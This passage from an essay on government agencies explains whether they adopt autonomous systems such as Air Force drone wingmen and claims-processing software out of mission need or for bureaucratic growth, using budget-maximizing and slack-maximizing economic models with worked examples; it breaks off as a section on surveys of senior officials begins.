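# Bureaucratic Incentives and the Adoption of Autonomous Systems in Government Agencies

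## Mission need and organizational growth: how to tell them apart

Bureaucratic incentives are the rewards that government organizations and their officials get for acting in certain ways: a bigger budget, more staff, wider authority, a promotion, or a better reputation. Economists and political scientists have used them since the 1960s to explain how governments spend money and which weapons armed forces buy. They now raise the question of whether agencies adopt autonomous systems because their work requires it or because adoption brings money, staff, and standing. The US Air Force plans to field hundreds of uncrewed combat aircraft, civilian agencies use software to decide claims and flag suspected fraud, and office staff are starting to delegate paperwork to AI.

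Whether an agency buys a system for mission need or for growth affects its restraint, meaning its willingness to decline a system it could have, or to limit or withdraw one it already uses. An agency that buys for need should stop when someone shows that the system is useless or too dangerous, but one that buys for growth can carry on despite the same evidence because the system still helps it grow.

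The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are jet-powered drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from the fighters' pilots. In June 2026, Anduril and General Atomics won the contracts to build the first CCAs, while six other companies were competing to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). By September, the secretary of the Air Force had announced a goal of at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*).

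There is a good case that the Air Force needs Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). Chinese missiles and air defenses have made control of the air harder to win, and a former Air Force secretary put the price of a CCA at roughly a third of a crewed fighter's, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) briefing *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026), also from CRS, reports that the average Air Force fighter is 27.4 years old, that China may have around 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030, and that the Air Force was 1,900 pilots short in fiscal 2024.

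The same study also contains evidence for organizational growth. The Air Force wants the drones to "augment—rather than replace" its crewed fighters. It has told Congress that it needs 1,558 crewed fighters by 2035, up from 1,098 in 2026, not counting CCAs. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since the new figure includes backup and reserve aircraft that the old one left out. For fiscal 2027, the Air Force requested $1.4 billion to develop CCAs and $5 billion to develop the F-47, its next crewed fighter. It is therefore proposing to add crewed aircraft as well as drones, even though it is short of pilots and expects a drone to cost a third as much. Either worry about China or a simple desire to be bigger could explain a request for more of both.

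### Where the money comes from, and who decides

An agency is a government organization funded mainly by a budget granted to it rather than by sales. Economists call it a bureau. The body that grants the budget, usually a legislature or a ministry, is its sponsor.

*The Executive Budget Process* (Riccard, 2024) divides the U.S. executive's part in budgeting into developing the president's budget proposal, submitting and justifying it to Congress, and carrying out what Congress enacts. Agencies draw up requests, and the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, fits them into a single plan. Congress then passes appropriations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* explains that an appropriation gives an agency "budget authority", which is permission to sign contracts that bind the Treasury to pay, rather than cash. The payments, called outlays,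 follow at a rate that varies with the activity. Congress can also add money during the year through a supplemental appropriation, or keep agencies funded through a continuing resolution when the regular bills are late.

These stages matter when inferring motives from budgets, because a request is evidence of what the agency and the White House wanted, which can differ a good deal from what Congress would pay for. For fiscal 2025 the Air Force asked for $557.1 million to develop CCAs. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended moving another $557.1 million to the drones from the crewed fighter program, because the Air Force had paused a contract there. Someone who looked only at the resulting CCA budget could easily mistake the senators' enthusiasm for the Air Force's.

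A firm that buys a useless robot eventually finds out because its costs rise and its customers can leave, but an agency has no such test. Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, traced this difference to the fact that an agency trades its whole output for a whole budget, while a firm sells by the unit. Congress never buys one more air patrol at a posted price, so the Air Force cannot learn from falling sales that it has bought the wrong aircraft. Niskanen called the Defense Department a "pure" case, unlike the Post Office and most hospitals, which sell part of what they produce. From this he built a theory in which agency heads seek the largest budget their sponsor will accept.

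"The agency decides" is also shorthand for a process that several groups influence. An agency head can order a reorganization, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did in July 2026 when he called for a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). Military users have a say in the requirement, the official statement of what a new system must do, and program offices run the acquisition, which covers development, testing and purchase. Legislators approve funding and can also restrict the agency's choices. Federal law sets a minimum number of fighters and forbids the Air Force to retire any F-22 before October 2027. Contractors make speculative investments. Anduril bought the small company behind its CCA design in 2023, well before it had a production order, and has since announced a factory in Ohio to build the aircraft. *The Many Lines of Defense*,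 an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, describes US acquisition as a shifting balance among companies, armed services and legislators, and argues that neither strategic need nor a unified military-industrial complex is a sufficient explanation.

### What counts as an autonomous system

Autonomous systems vary widely, but all are machines or programs that carry out a task, including choosing among actions, without a person directing each step.

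Weapons are at one end of the range. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override. International talks have no common definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the American definition within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

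Most military drones fall short of this. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by a former Army aviation officer, describes drones in Ukraine that can recognize a target or, if the radio link breaks, keep flying toward one the pilot has already chosen. They still need at least one human pilot. Collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) are larger and far more expensive, but they also work under human direction.

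Civilian agencies use autonomous systems that are purely software. A program may compare a claimant's reported income with tax records, conclude that the agency has overpaid and demand repayment. If no official reviews the case before the letter goes out, the program has made an enforcement decision. The newest use is in office work. The Pentagon has started a pilot program that uses AI to manage the classification of sensitive documents, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. The memo behind it says outdated procedures cause "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. An official would appeal to the mission whether the motive was mission need or organizational growth.

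### Three explanations and a problem with motives

An agency may adopt an autonomous system out of mission need, because the system does the agency's assigned job better or more cheaply. Or it may adopt one for organizational growth, because the system brings budget, staff, authority or prestige. A third possibility is that inertia makes agencies adopt too few systems and adopt them too late.

Steckler argues that inertia slows the military's adoption of AI, and he counts eight kinds of barrier, from immature technology and slow contracting to officers' attachment to the platforms they grew up with. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center explained why the service should not invest in more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." Steckler reads this as cultural resistance, which it surely was, but the general was also defending the pilots,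 aircraft and budgets that Army aviation already had. Inertia and growth are therefore harder to separate than they look, since an organization that protects its favorite activity will hold back some machines and embrace others. A slow agency may also just be careful, and Steckler himself wants to keep testing and oversight in modernized form.

Other motives come from outside the agency. Kurth (1984) tested four kinds of explanation (strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic) against the major US weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon years, and gave most attention to an economic one centered on the weapons industry. When industry interests drive a decision, the agency's own desire to grow may explain little of it.

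Asking officials about their motives also does little to distinguish mission need from organizational growth. Drake (2025), in *Military Bureaucracy and Decision-Making*, argues that people throughout the armed forces seek status and reputation, often without knowing it. Drake, a Marine colonel, compares the explanations given in the military to those of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Experimenters instructed one hemisphere to walk across the room. When they asked why, the patient, answering from the other hemisphere, made up a reason, that it was to get a snack, and believed it. In the book's foreword, an Army command sergeant major writes that for most of his career he thought the mission alone drove his decisions, but no longer does.

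This is suggestive, though Drake acknowledges that it is not a rigorously tested theory. And if any stated reason can be an unconscious cover story, no statement could count against the claim. Taking official reasons at face value is no better. Niskanen expected agencies to cite public "need" or military "requirement" whatever their real aims. He also thought that officials who want to do good would seek larger budgets too, since reform costs money. A growing budget is therefore weak evidence of selfishness.

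### Five tests

That leaves an agency's conduct as evidence. Niskanen admitted that critical tests of his theory were hard to devise, especially for an agency like the Defense Department that has no private counterpart. He suggested comparing such an agency with itself at different times, or with a similar one under another government. The five questions below can be used for such comparisons.

| Question | If need drives adoption | If growth drives adoption | If inertia prevails |
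|---|---|---|---|
| Does adoption follow threat or workload? | Orders rise and fall with the danger or the caseload | Orders follow the available money | Orders lag until a crisis |
| Does the agency welcome systems that shrink its staff? | Yes, if the work gets done as well for less | It welcomes additions and resists replacements | It is slow to accept either |
| Does it measure results? | It compares outcomes with the old method and reports bad news | It counts purchases, users and activity | It measures little, or by the old system's standards |
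| Does it stop when a system fails? | Yes, even if it loses the money | Only if it can keep the money | Late, because habit carries the program on |
| Does it move when a rival enters its territory? | Only if the rival's system works | It hurries to start its own program | It hardly reacts |

Timing is easy to check but can mislead, because a new threat usually brings a larger budget as well. The informative cases are those where either the threat or the budget grows while the other stays flat. It also matters who measures the threat. The figure of 1,558 fighters, for example, came from the Air Force's own analysis and war games. Ukraine is a clearer case because the enemy was already there, and need seems to have overcome inertia. Steckler reports that senior officials at first resisted small piloted drones as too low-tech, until demand from the front overrode them.

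Staffing probably separates need from growth best, because the two explanations predict opposite things there. The CCAs fit the need explanation poorly. Stassis reports that the Air Force expects them to fly many of the missions that crewed fighters fly now, but the plan gives up no crewed fighters. The Air Force can fairly reply that a drone that takes direction from a pilot still needs the pilot. Congress is also involved, since the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House have both backed fiscal 2027 bills that keep CCAs out of the fighter count. Where staff cuts come first, adopting a labor-saving system is weak evidence of what the agency wanted. The Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025, and an office that turns to AI after that may just be coping with the loss.

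What an agency measures can help show whether it is buying for mission need or for growth. During the Iraq war, an Army brigade commander reported that pairing drones with Apache helicopters raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, which is a rough measure of results. An intelligence official credited Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, with raising the number of targets processed in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and later to 5,000 with a large language model added. Those figures measure activity, and Steckler points out that the bombing of Iran that this targeting supported has struggled to bring strategic success. But deterrence is hard to measure, so an agency with poor measures may still be buying for need.

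Failure distinguishes need from the other two explanations but does not easily distinguish those two from each other. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with a drone called the Shadow. Units soon began leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed, but the Army kept the program until 2025 and was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing the program's end. Steckler, whose squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the project, blames a culture that promotes people who report success. An agency defending its budget would have acted in much the same way. The agency is not always to blame, however. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and the appropriations committees have repeatedly refused. But the Air Force meant to spend the money on a better drone, so it would have given up little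 by stopping.

Rivalry is the hardest of the five to interpret. An agency that copies a competitor may be guarding its territory, or it may have learned from the competitor that the system works. A service that starts its own program before the rival has any results can hardly be learning from them. Niskanen thought competition made agencies more efficient, and he complained of reformers' passion for merging agencies that do similar work. Hegseth's portfolio manager for unmanned systems is a step toward the consolidation Niskanen disliked. If the manager ends duplicate drone programs, the Pentagon may save money, but it will also have fewer rival programs whose results can be compared.

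## Economic models of what agencies maximize

An agency can grow by gaining a bigger budget, more staff, or more money that its managers are free to spend, and a machine that increases one of these may reduce another. Economists have therefore tried to work out what agency heads maximize and what follows from it. Their models show how an official who wanted, for example, a larger budget would respond to automation, though they cannot prove what any official wants. That response depends heavily on what the agency's sponsor knows and what it pays for.

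### An all-or-nothing offer

Niskanen argued in 1968 that an official's salary, perquisites, reputation, power and ease of managing the agency all increase with its total budget, so an official who wants any of them will try to enlarge it. He expanded the theory in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. The theory assumes that the agency head knows how much the sponsor values each level of service, but the sponsor does not know how cheaply the agency could produce it. The head can therefore offer a fixed quantity of service for a total budget, all or nothing, and the sponsor will accept any offer that leaves it slightly better off than having no service.

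A small example shows what happens next. Let Q be the number of units of service, which could be air patrols or decided claims, and let the sponsor's total value for them be

V = 100Q − Q²/2.

The first unit is worth almost 100 to the sponsor, and each further unit is worth less, until the hundredth adds nothing. After Q units, the next is worth 100 − Q. Suppose each unit costs 60. Output is efficient when the next unit is worth exactly what it costs, so 100 − Q = 60 and Q = 40. Those 40 units cost 2,400 and are worth 3,200 to the sponsor, which would gain 800 if it paid only their cost.

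A budget-maximizing agency head offers more than the efficient 40 units. The largest budget the sponsor will accept for Q units is V = 100Q − Q²/2, which rises until Q reaches 100, but the budget must also cover the cost, 60Q. The head therefore raises Q until the two are equal, at Q = 80. The agency gets 4,800, twice the efficient budget, and spends all of it on twice the efficient output. The waste is in the second 40 units, each of which costs 60 but is worth less than that to the sponsor. An auditor would find no idle staff or overpriced equipment.

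If automation cuts the unit cost to 40, efficient output rises to 60 units, which again cost 2,400. The budget-maximizing head could cover the cost of up to 120 units, but the sponsor wants no more than 100, so the head produces 100 and receives a budget of 5,000. Those units cost only 4,000 to produce, which leaves the agency with 1,000 of slack. Slack is the part of a budget above the lowest cost of producing the output, and managers can spend it as they like.

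The second half of that cost reduction does not increase the budget. Once the unit cost falls to 50, the agency produces 100 units on a budget of 5,000, and any further saving goes into slack. Niskanen concluded that new agencies and those with rising costs would be very cost-conscious, while older ones "couldn't care less". He expected an organization with many products, such as the Defense Department, to cut costs where its budget was tight and let them rise where the sponsor was already giving all it would give. So a budget maximizer might want cheap drones for one mission and be indifferent to them for another.

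Persuading the sponsor to want more output raises an agency's budget more than cutting costs does. If the agency head automates and then convinces the sponsor that each unit is worth 10 more than it had thought, the sponsor will accept 110 units on a budget of 6,050. The persuasion adds 1,050 to the budget, whereas the automation adds 200. Niskanen expected officials to spend a good deal of their time on promotion for this reason. A budget maximizer would rather present a drone as a new capability than as a cheaper substitute for an old one. The Air Force's wish to "augment" its crewed fighters is consistent with this, though military need could also explain it.

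### Budget or slack

An official may have little reason to want the 4,800 budget, because every cent of it goes on producing the service. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman compares two officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for his office, his secretary and himself. Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie, so Friedman proposes changing Niskanen's model so that officials maximize the surplus of their budget over the lowest possible cost of the service, rather than the budget itself. He ends by asking whether anyone else had suggested this.

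In *Toward a General Theory of Managerial Discretion* (1974), the Quebec economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger modeled managers who care about slack. Niskanen accepted much of the criticism of his earlier model the following year, and in his revised model officials benefit from both output and slack. Weimer (2013), a former student of Niskanen's, recalls in his memoir *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* that it became clear in evening seminars that Niskanen was bothered by his own original result. In the most common case, the agencies in that model produced too much but did so without waste, and Niskanen did not think real agencies behaved that way.

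If managers maximize slack alone, they choose the output at which V exceeds cost by the most, which is the efficient output. At a unit cost of 60, they produce 40 units, ask for a budget of 3,200 and keep 800 as slack. At a unit cost of 40, they produce 60 units, ask for 4,200 and keep 1,800. The sponsor gains nothing in either case, because the agency charges it the full value of the service.

A company's managers usually get some share of its profit, but civil service rules forbid agency managers to pay themselves the 1,800 left over. Weimer explains that they take it as perquisites instead, including the ease of not having to keep every employee fully occupied. They also have good reason to hide the surplus, since a sponsor that learned the true cost would offer less next year.

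Both versions of the theory therefore predict that agency heads will welcome automation that cuts costs, as long as the savings stay hidden, and will be reluctant to give it up. If the system turned out to make serious mistakes and the agency withdrew it, the budget maximizer would lose 200 in budget and 1,000 in slack, and the slack maximizer would lose 1,000 in slack and 1,000 in budget. An agency driven by mission need would have adopted the same system, but it would report the savings to its sponsor or spend them on service that the sponsor values at more than its cost.

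Officials may want both a large budget and slack. With a unit cost of 60, an agency could produce 60 units on a budget of 4,200 and have 600 in slack, an outcome between the two extremes. Wyckoff (1990) modeled this trade-off in *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time* and argued that economic growth gradually shifts the balance toward slack. Because slack is a small part of any budget, a richer sponsor will tolerate a large percentage increase in slack more easily than the same percentage increase in the whole budget. In his example, raising the salaries of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by ten percent is much easier than raising the Pentagon's budget by the same percentage.

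Wyckoff also describes an opposing argument by the economists Cullis and Jones. They argue that productivity tends to grow more slowly in government than in business, so public services become relatively more expensive and a budget maximizer eventually needs all of its money to cover its costs. If these rising relative costs have kept budget maximizers from building up slack, successful automation would remove that pressure. In the example above, slack rises from zero to 1,000 as the unit cost falls.

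### When the sponsor pays for staff

The incentives are very different if the sponsor pays for positions instead of output. Suppose each employee costs 60 and produces one unit, and free new software raises output per employee to one and a half units. The unit cost falls from 60 to 40, as before. The sponsor still cannot judge what a unit should cost, but it can count employees, and it pays 60 for each one the work requires.

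Before automation, an agency producing 80 units has 80 employees and a budget of 4,800. Afterward, it needs only 67 employees to produce 100 units, the most the sponsor wants, and its budget falls to about 4,000. The agency has lost a sixth of its money and staff, and it has no slack to make up for the loss. Its head would do better to refuse the software, or to buy it and find reasons to keep all 80 people. The head's motive is the same as before, but under the sponsor's formula it now leads the head to oppose automation instead of supporting it.

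In *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, Conybeare (1984) gives reasons why real agencies might favor either equipment or staff. Officials who want to spend as much as possible now may prefer expensive equipment with low running costs because it puts the spending up front. But if managers' salaries depend on how many people they supervise, or if they value having jobs to hand out, they will prefer a large staff. Studies of which tendency was stronger had been inconclusive.

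This limits what can be inferred about an agency's motives from its staffing. An agency that accepts staff cuts may still be pursuing growth if its sponsor pays for output and cannot see the savings, while officials who resist cuts might willingly automate under a different budget rule. Interpreting an agency's attitude toward labor-saving machines therefore requires knowing what its sponsor pays for.

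### Sponsors that set the terms

In Niskanen's model, the sponsor shows the agency the most it would pay for each level of service and then lets the agency choose the level. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that no sensible legislature would do this, and that in practice the legislature makes the final decision. In their model, a legislative committee pays a flat price per unit and decides how many units to buy. They illustrate this pricing with a congressional dispute over aircraft for supporting ground troops, in which each type of aircraft had a known price ($4.6 million for a Harrier) and the committee could order any number.

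The outcome then depends on whether the sponsor reveals its demand before the agency head quotes a price. In the example, the sponsor wants 100 − p units at a price of p per unit. If the head knows this, the head can choose the price that brings in the largest budget while covering costs. The total budget, p(100 − p), is largest at a price of 50, but that would not cover the unit cost of 60. The head therefore quotes 60, the true cost, and the sponsor buys 40 units, which is efficient. After automation lowers the unit cost to 40, the head can overcharge by quoting 50. The sponsor then buys 50 units for 2,500, of which 500 is slack, instead of the efficient 60 units.

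If the sponsor hides its demand and asks the agency to state its prices first, the agency head cannot tailor those prices to the demand. The head's best plan is to offer, at each possible price, as many units as that price will cover, which Miller and Moe show amounts to reporting the true cost. The sponsor then buys 60 units for 2,400 and gets the whole benefit of automation. The table below shows how the outcome of each arrangement changes when the unit cost falls from 60 to 40.

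| Arrangement | Output | Budget | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor knows the true cost | 40 → 60 | 2,400 → 2,400 | 0 → 0 |
| Niskanen: agency maximizes its budget | 80 → 100 | 4,800 → 5,000 | 0 → 1,000 |
| Migué and Bélanger: agency maximizes slack | 40 → 60 | 3,200 → 4,200 | 800 → 1,800 |
| Sponsor pays for positions | 80 → 100 | 4,800 → 4,000 | 0 → 0 |
| Miller and Moe: sponsor reveals its demand | 40 → 50 | 2,400 → 2,500 | 0 → 500 |
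| Miller and Moe: sponsor hides its demand | 40 → 60 | 2,400 → 2,400 | 0 → 0 |

Miller and Moe admit that a legislature may find it hard to hide what it wants, since every year's budget gives the agency another clue. But members come and go, so last year's decision is an imperfect guide, and the committee can dictate what information the agency must provide. The committee also knows what the agency wants, while the agency can only infer what the committee wants.

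Miller and Moe's result depends on the committee wanting roughly what the whole legislature wants. If the members who most want a service control the committee, and the agency knows their demand, Niskanen's outcome can return in full, and the agency in the example again produces 80 units on a budget of 4,800. They therefore blame oversized government more on how legislatures organize themselves than on agency heads.

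Their aircraft example also shows that the hidden-cost problem can survive even when a sponsor knows exactly what an autonomous system costs, because the sponsor may still not know what the service costs. Congress can easily learn the price of a drone, but it is much harder to find out how many patrols the drone will fly, how many mechanics it will need, or how many pilots the Air Force could do without once it has the drone.

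Spencer (1980), in *Outside Information and monopoly power*, found that even partial knowledge helps a sponsor. If the sponsor knows only that the agency's average cost curve crosses the sponsor's demand curve, the agency has at most the power of an ordinary monopolist, and it tends to produce too little instead of too much.

Conybeare reached a similar conclusion by pointing out that Niskanen's agency must collect the full value of every unit. It has to charge almost 100 for the first and less for each one after that, like a monopolist that knows the most its customers would pay for each unit. If the sponsor can insist on a single price or turn to another agency, the oversupply can disappear.

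In the example, a slack-maximizing agency that has automated asks 4,200 for 60 units that cost it 2,400. A second agency with the same software could offer them for 4,000, the first could then offer 3,800, and continued competition would push the price toward 2,400. Conybeare warns that the agencies may spend money advertising themselves and that the sponsor will have more organizations to monitor. The agencies would also have to be real substitutes, so two drone programs would give Congress a choice only if each could do the other's job.

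Conybeare also argues that an agency saves little by cutting back on some equipment, such as jet fighters. The equipment has hardly any use outside the agency, so the agency cannot sell it, and operating it takes a fairly fixed number of people. This applies equally to a drone fleet. An agency may therefore keep flying a disappointing aircraft because it has already paid for it and another flight costs little, even if the agency's head has no interest in growth.

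### Careers, interesting work and territory

All of these models treat an agency as if one person with one aim ran it. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs instead gave officials a mixture of aims that changes over an agency's life. In Conybeare's summary of the part closest to Niskanen, a young agency is full of "climbers", who see a growing budget as good for their careers. As it ages, it fills with "conservers", who mainly want to keep what they have. Many conservers have skills that other employers would not value much, so they have little prospect of leaving.

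Downs's theory predates today's autonomous systems, but it fairly clearly implies that climbers should like a system that comes with a new program to run, and should care less about whether it works well enough to last. Conservers should dislike anything that makes their routines or expertise obsolete. A new drone office and an old payments office could therefore respond in opposite ways to equally useful software.

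Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, doubted that senior officials care much about the size of their agency's total budget. Much of that money may pass straight through to pensioners, contractors or local governments without benefiting the officials themselves. His alternative, which he began to develop in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), became known as bureau-shaping. It holds that senior officials can enjoy the work itself, so they would rather work in small, high-status units that advise ministers than in large offices that process forms. They will reorganize an agency to create such units, even if it becomes smaller.

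Bureau-shaping senior officials should be happy to automate routine work. If software decides claims, they have fewer clerks to manage and more time for policy, and they may also get a prestigious AI unit to direct. Staff reductions are therefore part of the attraction, the opposite of what headcount funding would lead one to expect. The same officials should be much less keen on software that drafts advice to ministers. Agencies driven by mission need would also automate routine work first, because it is the easiest to automate, so this pattern alone can't show that bureau-shaping is the cause. A better test would be cases where AI could do senior officials' own work well.

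In a later survey of the field, *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, Dunleavy (2019) criticized the early models for assuming a "woefully uninformed" legislature. In *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) used interviews with senior civil servants to study how Britain moved government services into separately managed agencies. They judged Dunleavy's own bureau-shaping theory a significant advance on budget maximization but still flawed.

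The American political scientist James Q. Wilson emphasized agency independence, meaning control over one's own tasks and territory. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he argued that agency heads will turn down money and responsibilities that bring rivals, hostile constituencies or close supervision. J. Edgar Hoover, for instance, kept the FBI away from narcotics work for years because he feared it would corrupt his agents, even though it would have made the bureau bigger.

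For autonomous systems, this suggests that who controls a system can matter more to an agency than how much funding comes with it. An agency that hurries to build its own drone to protect its jurisdiction might refuse a better one that it had to share or that a central office controlled. The desire for independence can also discourage adoption. An agency head who expects an automated decision system to lead to lawsuits and hearings has a selfish reason to avoid it, whether or not it would help the public.

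### Counting AI as part of the agency

Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, bring AI directly into what an agency head wants. Their agency director chooses the number of routine workers (N_L), the number of expert staff (N_H) and the amount of AI (A), so as to maximize

U = B(N_L + N_H + θA) + αQ − C − P(A).

The function B is how much the director values a larger organization. Q is the agency's output, and α is the weight the director puts on it. C is the cost of staff and technology, and P is the political cost of using AI, such as hearings, bad press and complaints about fairness. Pieroni and Rossello Roig assume that this political cost grows faster and faster as the agency uses more AI. They also assume that expansion benefits the director less once the agency is large, because larger agencies attract more oversight.

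The most important symbol is θ (theta), which measures how much AI counts toward organizational size. If θ is 1, a unit of AI adds as much as another employee, and if θ is 0, it adds nothing, as one would expect if the sponsor looks only at headcount. θ is above zero if visible spending on technology makes the agency look modern and helps the director argue for more resources.

To find how much AI the director will choose, hold the staff constant and add one more small unit. The agency's size increases by θ, and each unit of size is worth B′ to the director, where the prime mark means the value of a small addition. The gain from size is therefore θB′. Output rises by Q_A, the extra output from that unit of AI, and the director values this at αQ_A. On the other side are the extra cost, C_A, and the extra political trouble, P′. The director keeps adding AI as long as the gains are greater,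 and stops when

θB′ + αQ_A = C_A + P′.

This holds unless a budget limit or ceiling on AI stops the director sooner. The term θB′ is the growth motive. Suppose the director values the service improvements from the next unit of AI at 9, but the unit would cost 10 and cause political trouble worth 2. On service alone, the director would decline it, since 9 is less than 12. But if θ is one half and an extra unit of size is worth 8, the growth motive adds 4, bringing the total benefit to 13, and the director buys the unit.

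The term αQ_A comes closest to mission need in the model, although Pieroni and Rossello Roig let α reflect pressure from politicians and the press as well as the director's own wish to do a good job. The formula still separates two influences that look the same from outside, since both lead to more AI.

The growth motive can also work against AI. In the model, if a director replaces three clerks doing routine work with one unit of AI, the size that counts toward B changes by θ − 3. This size shrinks unless the sponsor treats a unit of AI as equal to at least three employees. A director who buys AI to add to the existing staff may therefore resist using it to replace them. If θ is zero, every replacement reduces size, much as it did under headcount funding.

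This growth differs from the kind in Niskanen's model, where the agency head likes a larger budget and benefits from costs that the sponsor cannot see. The director in this model dislikes cost and likes having more people and machines, and hidden costs play no part. So an agency could adopt too much AI because it can keep the savings, because AI makes it look bigger, or both. A sponsor that audited costs perfectly would remove only the incentive to hide savings.

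The model treats elected politicians as an overseer who moves first and anticipates what the director will do. The overseer sets the budget, a ceiling on AI, and minimum staff numbers for routine and expert work. Politicians gain from better services and lose from higher spending, organized opposition to automation, and visible increases or decreases in the workforce. They gain nothing from the agency's size itself. They will allow some AI only if, starting from none, the benefit of better service outweighs the cost to taxpayers and the political damage. Pieroni and Rossello Roig infer that adoption will be slower before elections and where opponents are well organized.

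They also suggest that tight budgets encourage politicians to allow AI if it reduces costs. In their cost function, each unit of AI adds its own price, so any saving has to come from employing fewer people. But staff cuts are one of the things that hurt the overseer politically. For politicians who most want to save money, the cuts that produce the savings may therefore be the hardest part of adopting AI to accept.

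Three more propositions concern the workforce. AI reduces routine employment if the agency is above its minimum staff level and still has routine work. It increases expert employment if the budget allows, because the model assumes AI makes each expert more productive. When the staff minimum protects routine workers, the agency cannot replace them and adds experts instead. Pieroni and Rossello Roig think this protection can be useful while AI is unreliable, because it keeps people who can catch errors. But it also tends to reduce how much AI the agency adopts.

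The remaining proposition is that pay becomes more compressed when this happens, meaning that the median salary rises relative to the mean. The stated conditions do not guarantee this without a further assumption about how salaries are distributed. For example, an office with 80 clerks on $50,000 and 20 experts on $100,000 has a median salary of $50,000 and a mean of $60,000. If it hires 20 more experts, the median stays the same but the mean rises to about $66,700, so the median falls relative to the mean.

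The harder problem is that nobody has measured θ. The paper's staffing data record which occupations AI could affect, not which agencies use it, so they cannot show how much of any adoption came from the growth motive. The model implies that, if θ matters, agencies whose sponsors reward spending on AI should adopt more of it than agencies with similar work whose sponsors reward only results. They should also be quicker to add AI than to let it replace staff. A sponsor could test this by making agencies pay for new AI out of their existing budgets, since an agency that still wanted the system would probably have a use for it.

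## Budget data, surveys and experiments on officials' motives

Nobody has measured how much AI counts toward an agency's size, but researchers have tested the older claim that officials want larger budgets. They have studied what governments spend when costs change, what officials say they want, and what happens to officials' pay when their agencies grow. Most results go against the claim as Niskanen first made it, at least for American civil servants. The armed forces may be an exception, and the evidence is more favorable to a version of the claim based on slack.

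### Spending when costs change

The economist Thomas McGuire published the first direct test of the budget-maximizing model in 1981. He noticed the model's odd prediction that an agency's total budget should fall if a service becomes more expensive to produce. Niskanen acknowledged this prediction in *A Reassessment* (1996), a review of his own theory.

The reason is that a budget-maximizing agency already charges its sponsor everything the service is worth. When costs rise, the agency can't afford to produce as much, and the smaller output is worth less to the sponsor. In the earlier example, a rise in unit cost from 60 to 70 cuts output from 80 units to 60 and the budget from 4,800 to 4,200. Economists call this kind of demand elastic, meaning that quantity falls by a larger percentage than price rises. A sponsor that knew the true cost might instead spend more as costs rose. At a unit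 cost of 30 it would buy 70 units for 2,100, and at 40 it would buy 60 units for 2,400.

McGuire concluded that existing research on the demand for public services did not support Niskanen's prediction, and that research on the demand for public employees did not support a related one. Niskanen thought the evidence was mixed but mostly supported him, and cited estimates showing elastic demand for state and local services. He conceded that such estimates could not be conclusive, because nobody knows how elastic the public's own demand is. If voters wanted far fewer police patrols when patrols became more expensive, even an honest police department's budget would fall.

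The same problem arises in judging automation by what happens to the budget afterward. If a machine lowers the unit cost from 60 to 50, the budget maximizer's budget rises from 4,800 to 5,000. But a well-informed sponsor would also spend more, 2,500 instead of 2,400, because it would want more of the service at the lower unit cost. An agency's budget may therefore grow after it buys drones just because Congress wants more of what the agency provides at the new price.

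The economist Thomas Borcherding estimated how much of government's growth came from greater public demand by relating that growth to income, wealth and population. He concluded that demand explained only about half of it (reported in Kiewiet, 1991, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*). Officials could be responsible for the other half, but so could legislators, or the statistics could have missed some of what voters wanted. Niskanen accepted that none of these tests separates the political explanation from the bureaucratic one.

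The evidence he found most convincing came from school districts in Oregon and New York. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal studied what happens when voters can accept a proposed school budget or reject it and get a fallback budget instead. A low fallback should make voters accept more spending than they would like, since the alternative is worse. Districts where the fallback was too low to keep schools open spent about 15 percent more per student than districts where it was enough.

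This is good evidence that whoever writes the proposal can use it to get more money. It is weaker evidence of why they want the money, and school boards are often elected, so the proposer may be a politician rather than a bureaucrat. If the finding carries over to Congress, an agency should have more leverage with a new program than with an established one. If Congress rejects an increase for an existing aircraft, the program usually keeps something like last year's budget, but if it rejects a new drone, the agency may not get the drone.

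### What senior officials say they want

Researchers can at least question officials directly in a survey. In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002), the political scientist Julie Dolan used research she did in 1996 and 1997 to compare the spending preferences of the American public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top managers in the federal civil service. If these managers were budget maximizers, they should have wanted more spending than the public did, especially on their own agencies' programs.

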